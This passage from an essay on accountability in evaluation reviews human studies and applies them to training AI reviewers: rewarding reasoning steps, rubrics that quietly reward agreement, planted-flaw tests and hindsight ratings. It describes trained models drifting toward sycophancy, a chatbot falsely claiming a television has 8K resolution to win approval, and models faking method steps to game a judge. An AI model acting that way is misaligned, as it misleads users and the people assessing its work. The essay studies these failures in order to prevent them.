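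Using more information can also do harm. The students who let Robert's tennis and cheerfulness dilute the evidence of his study hours were accountable for their method, because they expected to be interviewed about how they had used the information.

### Tasks that don't add up

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the benefit of process accountability depends on the task. In three experiments, people learned to make a judgment from several cues. Process accountability consistently produced better judgments than outcome accountability when each cue simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but not when the effect of one cue depended on another.

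The meal-kit plan is partly a task of the second kind. Suppose each kit sells for $60 and the food costs $45. If delivery costs $10, the company makes $5 a kit, so a customer who buys 20 kits is worth $100 and one who buys ten is worth $50. If delivery costs $20, the company loses $5 a kit, so it loses more on loyal customers. A reviewer who adds points for loyal customers and subtracts points for delivery has a method that is easy to explain, but it rewards loyalty even when loyalty increases the company's losses.

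De Langhe and colleagues think people judge either by working out how much each cue matters and combining the cues, or by recalling similar cases and judging by resemblance. Having to explain their method improved the first kind of judgment and left the second unchanged. The benefit varied with people's analytical intelligence and thinking style.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit in either kind of task. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 50, how poisonous invented bugs were, using the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. These features multiplied one another's effects. Everyone practised on the same 25 bugs, judging each ten times. After 20 of these 250 estimates, chosen at random,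 one group had to explain the estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it.

On new bugs, people who had practised explaining had an average error of 6.2 points, compared with 5.5 for people who had only made estimates. A statistical comparison favoured no difference by between five and six to one. Hoffmann and colleagues had expected explanations to push people toward weighing cues, which would have hurt them in this task, but found no such shift. In a second experiment, with 110 people and a task in which the cues added up, the errors were 6.2 with explanations and 5.8 without. Explaining made people less confident, but only about the estimate they had just explained.

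The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. Hoffmann and colleagues paid everyone for accuracy and showed them the correct answer after each practice estimate, so they were testing whether explanations add anything to outcome accountability. De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability. Perhaps explaining adds little once people want to be right and quickly learn when they are wrong. People who review business plans rarely get such feedback, so the result may not apply to them.

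### Ten months of forecasts

Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Chang and colleagues instead followed 1,850 people through a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. All the participants took the same training in forecasting habits, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then assigned them at random to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method, or both.

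Accuracy meant the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance, and a 25% chance of not happening, scores this if it happens:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

The score for method had two halves. One counted habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, following links to news stories and including links in explanations. For the other, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful the written explanations were and how well they applied the training.

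| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Method and accuracy | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

Outcome accountability produced the best forecasts, contrary to what most of the laboratory work suggests. Its advantage was smaller for individual forecasters than for group averages, and barely significant for individuals. People who answered for accuracy did no better than those who answered for method on early questions, but they did better on later ones, presumably because they had more reason to drop habits that weren't working. On both early and later questions, people who answered for both accuracy and method did about as well as those who answered for accuracy alone.

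A group that wasn't held accountable for anything did much worse, scoring 0.411, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to it or given them the training.

In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended habits more were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them had the least accurate forecasts. Chang and colleagues suspect that process accountability discourages people from experimenting. Some forecasters may also have supplied the links and comments without doing the thinking that used to go with them, although the researchers hadn't told them exactly which habits counted. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that better guidelines might have changed the result.

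Process accountability helped by making explanations more persuasive. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after reading an explanation by someone held accountable for their method, and 85% of all such changes were improvements. But each change improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group the explanation came from.

This doesn't support letting the author vote on the review. Holding forecasters accountable for accuracy made sense in the tournament because every question had a clear answer and they soon learned it. A vote cast seconds after the author reads the review shows only whether the author liked it. The tournament also provides little evidence about conformity, since nobody judging the forecasters wanted a particular prediction about North Korea.

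### When the evaluator knows what the manager thinks

Some of process accountability's good record may come from how researchers designed their experiments. Patil and colleagues point out that people who answered for their method seldom knew which methods the evaluators favored. People who answered for outcomes often knew the standard, such as a statistical model's prediction. The first group therefore faced an audience whose views they didn't know, which by itself makes people think more carefully.

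The groups often differed in tone as well. People who answered for their method usually expected an interview about their thinking, which can feel like respectful interest, whereas many who answered for outcomes were only offered money for good results. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, adds that some experimenters ask the outcome group to justify the result and others ask for no explanation. A difference between two such groups could come from the focus on method, the unknown standard, the friendlier treatment or the need to explain.

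In real organisations, people generally know the approved method and can conform to that instead. The advertising staff who gave research more or less weight depending on what their bosses respected did this, which Brown calls "policy bolstering" in *Do the Right Thing*. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) studied two opposite errors, following the rules too closely and straying too far from them. Chang and colleagues cite this line of work as finding that people held accountable for following well-defined guidelines tend to fall back on standard practice.

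Auditing offers a closer test. Auditors check a company's accounts, and they often know the opinions of the manager who reviews their work. They also have a reason to agree with them. *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors’ Performance* (Duh, Lin and Liao, 2016) cites a study in which subordinates got better performance ratings when their files agreed with the reviewer's opinion.

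Duh and colleagues gave 78 auditors at a large firm the accounts of a company that makes game players. Customers owed the company an unusual amount of money, and the company had offered an explanation. The auditors rated from 1 to 10 how well the explanation accounted for the change in the amount owed, and listed the evidence they had considered. Some knew that their manager was sceptical of the company's explanations, some knew that the manager trusted those explanations, and some knew nothing about the manager's view. All of them expected to answer the manager's questions and give reasons for their rating, either face to face or by email.

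| Manager's view | Review | Rating of the explanation | Evidence listed for it | Evidence listed against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Face to face | 5.85 | 0.85 | 2.46 |
| Unknown | Face to face | 5.83 | 1.25 | 1.92 |
| Trusting | Face to face | 6.92 | 2.85 | 0.08 |
| Sceptical | Email | 5.46 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Unknown | Email | 5.21 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Trusting | Email | 6.38 | 1.38 | 0.38 |

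The auditors' ratings moved about one point toward the manager's view, and the evidence they listed moved much further. Among auditors who expected a meeting, the 13 with a sceptical manager listed a total of 32 pieces of evidence against the explanation, while the 13 with a trusting manager listed one. The two groups listed similar amounts of evidence overall, about 3.3 and 2.9 items per auditor, so they weren't just saving effort.

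Having to give reasons didn't stop these auditors from conforming. It may only have led them to collect reasons the manager would like. The experiment can't show whether they overlooked the other evidence or saw it and left it out, since they wrote their lists after giving the rating. Nor can it show who was right, because the case had no correct answer. The auditors who didn't know the manager's view gave ratings close to those given by auditors with a sceptical manager, so scepticism may be an auditor's normal attitude. The instructions also mixed the managers' opinions with their working styles, since the trusting manager cared about speed and the sceptical one about detail.

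Reviews by email made the evidence less one-sided but left the gap between the ratings almost unchanged. Duh and colleagues conclude that email reduces conformity under process accountability but not under outcome accountability. The design doesn't support that wording, because every auditor had to supply both a rating and evidence, so none was accountable for only the method or only the rating.

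Kim, Trotman and Fargher (2015), in *The comparative effect of process and outcome accountability in enhancing professional scepticism*, assigned auditors to either process or outcome accountability. Those who expected to justify how they reached their judgments were more sceptical than those who expected to justify the judgments themselves, and the difference was larger for novices than for experienced auditors. This is encouraging, since sceptical auditors should be harder to persuade. But a sceptical auditor isn't necessarily independent, because an auditor whose manager is sceptical can conform by being sceptical too.

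In three experiments by Pike, Curtis and Chui, auditors assessed a risk already knowing their manager's figure. Both experienced and inexperienced auditors moved toward that figure, the inexperienced ones more. Inexperienced auditors did better if they evaluated a set of risk factors before turning to the client. In the last experiment, prompting them to think carefully and making them less accountable to the manager brought their judgments into line with those of experienced auditors who didn't know any manager's view. Following a good method seems to have helped, but having to answer to the manager for the result did not.

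There is therefore little direct evidence that process accountability prevents conformity. Such accountability can make people more thorough and auditors more sceptical, but none of these experiments varied both what evaluators were accountable for and whether they knew the audience's view, as a proper test would. Duh and colleagues' findings on auditors are a good reason to expect that an evaluator who knows the desired verdict will produce a method that supports it.

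### Rewarding a model's reasoning step by step

Developers can also reward a language model for how it reaches an answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a judge can score each step as well as the final answer. This makes sense in mathematics, where a model can get the right number through two mistakes that cancel out. Rewarding only the answer would reinforce both mistakes.

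Rewarding steps in mathematics is closer to outcome accountability for a series of small outcomes than to process accountability, because a judge can usually establish whether a step is correct. Someone judging a consultant's method, by contrast, asks whether the approach was reasonable given what the consultant knew, and a reasonable approach can still lead to a wrong answer.

Keeping the criteria secret should protect a model's judgment less than it protects a person's. A consultant who doesn't know the criteria prepares thoroughly because the judge might ask about anything. But after training on thousands of scores from the same judge, a model will have picked up the habits that the judge scores highly, even if nobody wrote the criteria down.

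A model's written steps also may not be what produced its verdict. The author's proud tone might make the model more likely to give praise, and the model might then write a respectable calculation that ends in praise. A judge who sees only the calculation would reward it. People can also justify a verdict this way, and Duh and colleagues' auditors may have done so when they listed their evidence.

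If the judge is biased, scoring steps can make matters worse. Suppose the author of the meal-kit plan scores a review in four steps, giving an average of 0.8 to steps that agree with the plan and 0.6 to equally sound steps that challenge it. If the developer averages the steps, an agreeable review gets 0.8 and a critical one 0.6, just as if the author had scored each review once. But a developer may prefer to multiply the scores, on the reasoning that one bad step spoils an argument:

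- agreeable review: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41
- critical review: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.13

The agreeable review now scores three times as high instead of a third higher.

Step scores also show more precisely what to change. An author's thumbs-down on a whole review could be due to its length, its tone or the paragraph about delivery, but if the author gives the delivery step a low score, training acts on that step directly.

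These numbers are only an illustration, but people do seem to let their dislike of the verdict affect their scores for the parts, as the NeurIPS authors did. The bias has less effect where a step can be checked. The price multiplied by the number of kits either gives the revenue in the plan or doesn't, whatever the author feels about the business.

### Rubrics that reward agreement without mentioning it

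Developers can give an AI judge a rubric for reviews that nobody can check line by line. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a harmless-sounding rubric can make a model more sycophantic. They started with 3,602 values, such as courtesy and empathy, from a study of how AI models behave in real conversations, and chose 20 that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour agreement.

An AI model then wrote two rubrics for each value, one that emphasised it and one that prioritised its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but a judge using the rubric for supportiveness would reward replies that "validate" the user's views and mark down replies that challenged them. Under the paired rubric, the judge would reward replies that expressed appropriate doubt and pointed out limitations. The rubric for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually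 wrong".

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each rubric. The model wrote eight replies to each message, another AI model scored them from 1 to 5, and the training compared each reply with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reply's reward − average reward of the eight) / spread of the eight rewards

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. Dividing by the spread lets a small preference have as much effect as a large one. If seven replies score 4 and a slightly warmer one scores 5, the warmer reply gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the others about −0.4. These advantages would be the same if the seven had scored 1 instead of 4. A judge who only slightly prefers agreement can therefore push a model firmly toward it, provided the replies are otherwise equally good.

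After 1,000 rounds of training, the researchers tested each copy on more than 3,000 messages that invited it to agree when it shouldn't. Here are the rates of inappropriate agreement for the different kinds of rubric:

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| No particular value | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20) | 36.93% |

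The emphasised rubrics produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed rubrics they were paired with. The emphasised rubric produced more in all 20 pairs, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. But the suppressed rubrics actively rewarded criticism. Compared with the rubric that favoured no particular value, the emphasised ones raised inappropriate agreement by only about two points.

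That effect is small, given that the rubrics came close to explicitly requiring agreement. But the gap was still growing, from 0.34 points after ten rounds to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so longer training might have widened it further. The results come from one small model and one training method, and larger models could respond more or less strongly.

The researchers had also picked values they expected to cause trouble. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some emphasised rubrics increased inappropriate agreement compared with their pairs and others reduced it. "Self-expression" increased it, while "realistic expectations" and "intellectual objectivity" reduced it. Whether a rubric makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on which replies its criteria reward, and a pleasant name can hide that. Under the courtesy rubric, for instance, a great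 reply "never contradicts or embarrasses the user", which is far more than most people mean by courtesy.

### Two rubrics for the meal-kit review

A company that wanted its chatbot to be supportive might score reviews of business plans by whether the review:

- strengthens the author's confidence
- works within the author's assumptions
- leaves out doubts that the author didn't raise
- suggests a next step.

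Each criterion sounds like something a good mentor might do. Together they penalise a reviewer for mentioning the renewal assumption or the cost of delivery. A sounder rubric would ask whether the review:

- recalculates the forecast and shows what happens if some subscribers cancel
- compares the main costs with the budget and correctly identifies any that are missing
- ties every compliment and every criticism to something in the plan
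- reaches a verdict that follows from its findings.

Now take three reviews. The candid one shows that the business loses money once it pays for delivery, and suggests testing demand in one town. The flattering one admires the brand, accepts the forecast and suggests advertising more. The hostile one calls the founder naive and the market hopeless, without looking at the figures. If the reward is the share of criteria that a review meets, they score as follows:

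| Review | Supportive rubric | Sounder rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Flattering | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Hostile | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The flattering and hostile reviews each get a quarter of the points under the sounder rubric because their verdicts follow from their findings. But the findings are worthless, so a criterion that rewards only this consistency isn't enough.

The choice of rubric could make a large difference. Suppose a model starts out writing the candid review 70% of the time and the flattering one 30%. In Shapira and colleagues' idealised formula, with a training strength of 2, the supportive rubric would raise the flattering share to 66%, and the sounder one would cut it to 9%. Real training is messier, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a much smaller effect, which is a reason not to take these figures literally.

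Rewarding criticism for its own sake would be no better. If the rubric required blunt language and at least five weaknesses, the hostile review would beat the candid one, and anyone reviewing a good plan would have to invent faults. A developer can check a rubric for either bias by using it to score reviews of two plans, one weak and one strong. An unfavourable review should score highest for the weak plan, and a favourable one for the strong plan. The supportive rubric fails on the weak plan, and the blunt rubric fails on the strong one.

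Even the sounder rubric depends on what the judge knows. One of the randomly chosen rubrics in the experiment, for "balanced criticism", rewarded praise and criticism "in proportion to what the content actually merits". To apply that rubric, a judge must already know how good the content is. A judge who didn't realise that meal kits need refrigerated delivery would give full marks to a review that missed the problem. More specific criteria, such as "notices the missing delivery cost", are easier to apply, but whoever writes them has to review the plan first.

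A model may also learn to imitate a good method without following it. It could list every major cost and write "included" beside each one, whether or not it was in the budget. This is why the second criterion includes the word "correctly" and why the judge has to compare the list with the plan. The judge should probably see the plan without the author's remark about being proud of it, since AI judges are also language models and may shift toward the author's view.

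The author would also be a poor choice to apply the rubric. An author who believes that customers will happily pay for delivery would decide that the candid review was wrong about a missing cost, and would mark it down on the criterion meant to reward it.

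## Giving the judgment to someone other than the person judged

If a plan's author will misapply even a sound rubric, the obvious next step is to have someone else judge the review. The best evidence that this works outside a laboratory comes from pollution audits.

Courts in the Indian state of Gujarat require highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit each year. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. A plant that disliked one auditor's report could hire another, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work. An auditor who filed false reports could in theory lose their licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

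Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
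- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks earned more. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also checked some plants that were still under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors at those plants had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors had reported 73% of readings just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Some of the plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because writing down a passing figure is cheaper than measuring. Such reports are almost as uninformative as those of the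 reviewer who always reports the author's own score.

The new system made reports much more honest. Under the old system, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges found it across all pollutants. Under the new one, the gap was about five points. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particulate readings under the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

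About six months after the last audits, pollution readings were also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small violation but often did so for a huge one, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system contributed to it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

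### Which part of the reform mattered

Every plant under the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubt that some would work without the others. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If there are checks but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still get work by being lenient.

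Two findings hint at the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system when pay for accuracy began. That pay began at all those plants at the same time, so something else that changed for them that year could have caused the jump. Firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, which suggests that the checks had an effect of their own.

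An AI developer that removes users' votes from training has copied only part of the reform. Users can still shop around for a chatbot, as plants did for auditors, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to an AI that took their side. If the developer then releases whichever version brings the most users back, users are still judging the AI that evaluates them.

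The repeat checks are harder to copy, because nobody can measure the quality of a business plan the way anyone with the right equipment can remeasure the particulates in a chimney. Developers have several partial substitutes.

### Judges with no stake in the verdict

The simplest alternative is to pay someone other than the author to compare the reviews, since the NeurIPS evaluators who weren't authors showed no strong preference for favourable ones. The judges can also be specialists, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers could list between zero and five criticisms, so they had less reason to invent faults in a good paper.

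Outside judges are less biased than authors, but one judge's score is not very reliable. When two people at NeurIPS scored the same two reviews and neither rated them equal, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model in which a score depends on the review's quality, the evaluator's general severity, and chance. Their estimates imply that quality accounts for only about 34% of the variation in a single outside expert's scores. If ten experts scored each review, quality would account for about 84% of the variation in their average.

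Averaging judges' scores can't remove an error that all the judges share. In Goldberg and colleagues' trial, useless padding led outside experts to score coverage 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and averaging the scores of ten such experts would leave about the same error.

The strain on paid annotators that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about could cause a shared error of this kind. If a fraction f of judgments come from people under strain, and strain makes them more likely by δ to choose a soothing reply, then:

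shift in the overall preference = f × δ

With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favour of the soothing reply. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the soothing reply 0.12 higher than the alternative. In the idealised formula for preference training, that difference would raise the share of soothing replies from 30% to about 33% at a training strength of 1, and to about 44% at a strength of 5.

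Hiring more annotators under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift, and might not even make the average much more precise, because people who share an employer, a schedule and a diet of upsetting material may make similar choices. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges is:

effective number = N / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

N is the total number of judges, n is the size of each group, and ρ is the correlation within a group. A thousand annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

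All these inputs are illustrative. Most public evidence of strain concerns people who screen violent or abusive content, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who rank chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether annotators' preferences drift during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts, after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. Recruiting judges who work under different conditions should also help, since their errors are less likely to coincide.

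### Testing reviewers on planted flaws

Judges can score a review without relying on their opinion of it if they already know what it should have found. A developer can take a sound piece of work, insert an error, and reward the reviewer for catching it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an early version of this approach, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained partly on programs with deliberately inserted bugs. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, even though they typically spent 50 minutes on each program. Some contractors lacked the specialist knowledge they needed, so better-qualified people might have done better.

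In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems combined caught 93. Litvak had created the seven that every system missed by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. This suggests that AI reviewers could also miss the most serious fault in the meal-kit plan, which is that it leaves out the cost of delivery.

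A catch rate alone is easy to inflate, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch every error. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does, by having a system review four copies of each paper, one clean and three with planted errors. The planted errors are general, mathematical, numerical or in citations, and range from subtle to blatant. Complaints about the clean copy count as false alarms, but a published paper may contain real errors, and a reviewer who found one would lose marks for it.

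*PaperCritic* (2026) builds a penalty for false alarms into training. It rewards an AI reviewer for two things. Precision is based on how sound and substantial the reviewer's points are, and recall is the share of a set of good reference points that the review covers. The reward is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a plan has four faults, and precision is the share of a review's points that are correct. A review that makes five points, two of them correct, has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.44. A review that makes 40 points and covers all four faults has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, so it scores only 0.18. The trained reviewer outperformed leading general models on papers like those in its training, and the skill carried over to code, legal contracts and feedback on stories.

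All these methods need someone to establish what the faults are, which is hard even when the faults are planted. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used an automated process to insert errors into 74 scientific papers. The researchers checked 40 of the insertions and judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. A reviewer trained on such material would sometimes earn a reward for objecting to something correct.

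Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes people make. Someone can delete the delivery cost from a sound meal-kit plan and be sure the new version is worse, but it is much harder to plant a lack of demand. Finding every planted fault also doesn't show whether a reviewer can weigh the faults and reach a sensible verdict.

### Waiting for the consequences

A user who rates advice immediately can only judge the outcome they expect, and the advice itself shapes that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to break this link by letting the judge see what happened before giving a rating.

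In their main experiment, a chatbot advised people who were shopping for products such as televisions. The chatbot could see which of three models had a required feature, such as 8K resolution, but the shopper had to ask. The researchers scored the result as follows:

- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- −1 if the shopper bought something without the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable model divided by the price paid.

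Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely says that one does, the shopper is pleased, buys it and ends up with −1. If the chatbot is honest, the shopper is disappointed and leaves with 0. The lie gets the better rating if the shopper rates the chatbot immediately, but the worse one if the shopper waits until the television arrives.

Real consequences take time and can hurt people, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them. Another simulated person chose what to buy, learned whether it met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot. The simulator isn't given the chatbot's pitch when it predicts what happens, so a more optimistic pitch can't improve the simulated result. When the researchers trained chatbots on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the shoppers' actual results got worse. When they used ratings given in hindsight, both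 improved.

They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 real people, who gave ratings from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result for the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not show that one chatbot was much worse than the other, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

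It is less clear that the honesty comes with less sycophancy. On a separate test, 68.5% of answers were sycophantic before either kind of training, 70% after training on immediate ratings, and 67% after training on hindsight ratings.

Shopping is also an unusually easy case because a table lists whether the television has 8K resolution. A simulator for the meal-kit plan would have to predict how many people subscribe and how soon they cancel. If the simulator overlooked the cost of delivery, hindsight would reward the reviewer for overlooking it too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a simulator may not capture such long chains of cause and effect.

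Waiting for the real result avoids the simulator but may take a year or more, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model. The result also depends partly on luck. And some advice prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. In the study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further before giving their second rating. Similarly, an author who abandons a plan after a harsh review never discovers whether it would have worked. Ratings based on real outcomes would therefore expose reviewers who encouraged bad plans more often than reviewers who talked people out of good ones.

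### Correcting scores for the verdict

Sometimes an organisation has nothing but the ratees' scores. It may still be able to correct them, because it usually knows which verdict each person received. Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, developed a method for universities, where students rate the teachers who grade them, and for conferences, where authors rate their reviewers. They assume that each rating has three parts:

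rating = true quality + bias from the verdict + chance

They don't assume any particular size for the bias, only its order. Someone who received a better verdict has a bias at least as high as someone who received a worse one. The method then looks for the qualities and biases that respect this order and make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (rating − quality − bias)² + κ × sum of bias²

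The higher the number κ, the less the method attributes to bias. It attributes as much as it can to bias when κ is zero and nothing when κ is infinite, in which case the estimated quality is the average rating.

Suppose two chatbots review business plans, and the plans' authors rate each review from 1 to 10. The authors give the stern chatbot's two unfavourable reviews a 2 and a 4, and the kind chatbot's two favourable reviews a 6 and an 8.

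| κ | Estimated quality, stern chatbot | Estimated quality, kind chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain averages) | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

If the plain averages are right, the author who gave the stern chatbot a 4 was one point too generous, and the author who gave the kind chatbot a 6 was one point too harsh. That contradicts the assumption, since the second author had the better verdict. Estimates of 4 for the stern chatbot and 6 for the kind one remove the contradiction, with biases of −2, 0, 0 and +2. Estimates of 5 and 5 would also fit perfectly, with biases of −3, −1, +1 and +3. When several answers fit, the method picks the one with the smallest biases, which here is 4 and 6. This halves the kind chatbot's lead but doesn't show that the lead is real.

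To choose κ, Wang and colleagues sort each teacher's or reviewer's ratings by verdict and split them into neighbouring pairs. They use one rating from each pair in the estimate and hold back the other. For each candidate κ, the method predicts the held-back ratings from the biases of their nearest neighbours, and it keeps the κ that predicts best. Wang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true qualities when the ratings contain only bias or only chance, given enough ratings and certain assumptions about how the biases are distributed. They have no such proof for a mixture of the two.

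They tested the method on simulated ratings, some based on real grades from ten sessions of a business statistics course. It usually beat plain averages when bias was substantial. It could do worse when there was no bias, especially if one teacher's students all had better grades than another's. In that case, the method sometimes treated chance variation as bias, and correcting for it made equally good teachers look different. Because the ratings were simulated, the tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for real teachers or reviewers.

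For AI reviews, the method has an advantage over Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreement, because the developer only needs to know the verdict each author received, not which of the author's beliefs are false. It could help a company compare a stern version of a chatbot with a kind one. But each version has to give both favorable and unfavorable verdicts. If a chatbot praises every plan, the ratings it receives don't show how authors would have reacted to criticism.

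The assumed order may also be wrong. An author who already suspects that a plan is hopeless might resent praise and welcome an unfavourable review. The correction also deals only with bias that depends on the verdict, so a review can still get extra points for its length or charm.

### What the author should still judge

Removing users from the process altogether would lose information that only they have. The author of the meal-kit plan knows whether the aim is a full-time living or a weekend business, and whether the review made sense to someone who has never read a balance sheet. *PaperCritic* leaves clarity and interest out of its reward because they are subjective, but even a sound review is of little use if nobody can follow it.

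Authors who have seen an unfavourable verdict rate the review lower, even on narrow questions such as whether the reviewer understood the paper. On that question, the gap at NeurIPS was 1.12 points on a five-point scale.

In *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) propose asking authors to score their reviewers before seeing the verdict. Authors would first receive only the reviewer's summary of the paper, its strengths and any questions. They would score how well the reviewer had understood the paper and whether the questions showed careful reading. They would then see the weaknesses and the overall rating, but couldn't change their scores. The conference would average each reviewer's scores over several papers, pass them to the meta-reviewers, and award badges that reviewers could display on their professional profiles.

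Nobody has yet tested whether this removes the bias. Authors could probably guess the verdict from a short list of strengths. Kim and colleagues recognise that reviewers might pad the list to earn better scores, and suggest limiting its length. It might be safer to leave the strengths for the second stage too, and first show authors only the summary and the questions.

A chatbot reviewing a plan could follow a similar sequence. It would ask about the author's aims before starting, then summarise the plan and ask whether the summary was right. If it had missed that subscribers have signed one-year contracts, the author could point this out, and the chatbot would deserve a low score for understanding. An outside judge would assess the verdict. The author would still have some influence over the chatbot, but Fredholm's experiment suggests that the verdict could still be accurate. Raters who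 expected to face the person they graded became more accurate when they also had to answer to a faculty member.

Asking the author whether the review was clear is harder, because they can't answer until they have read the criticism. A developer could instead test the author by asking which cost the reviewer thought was missing. An author who answers "delivery" has understood the review, even if they hated it.
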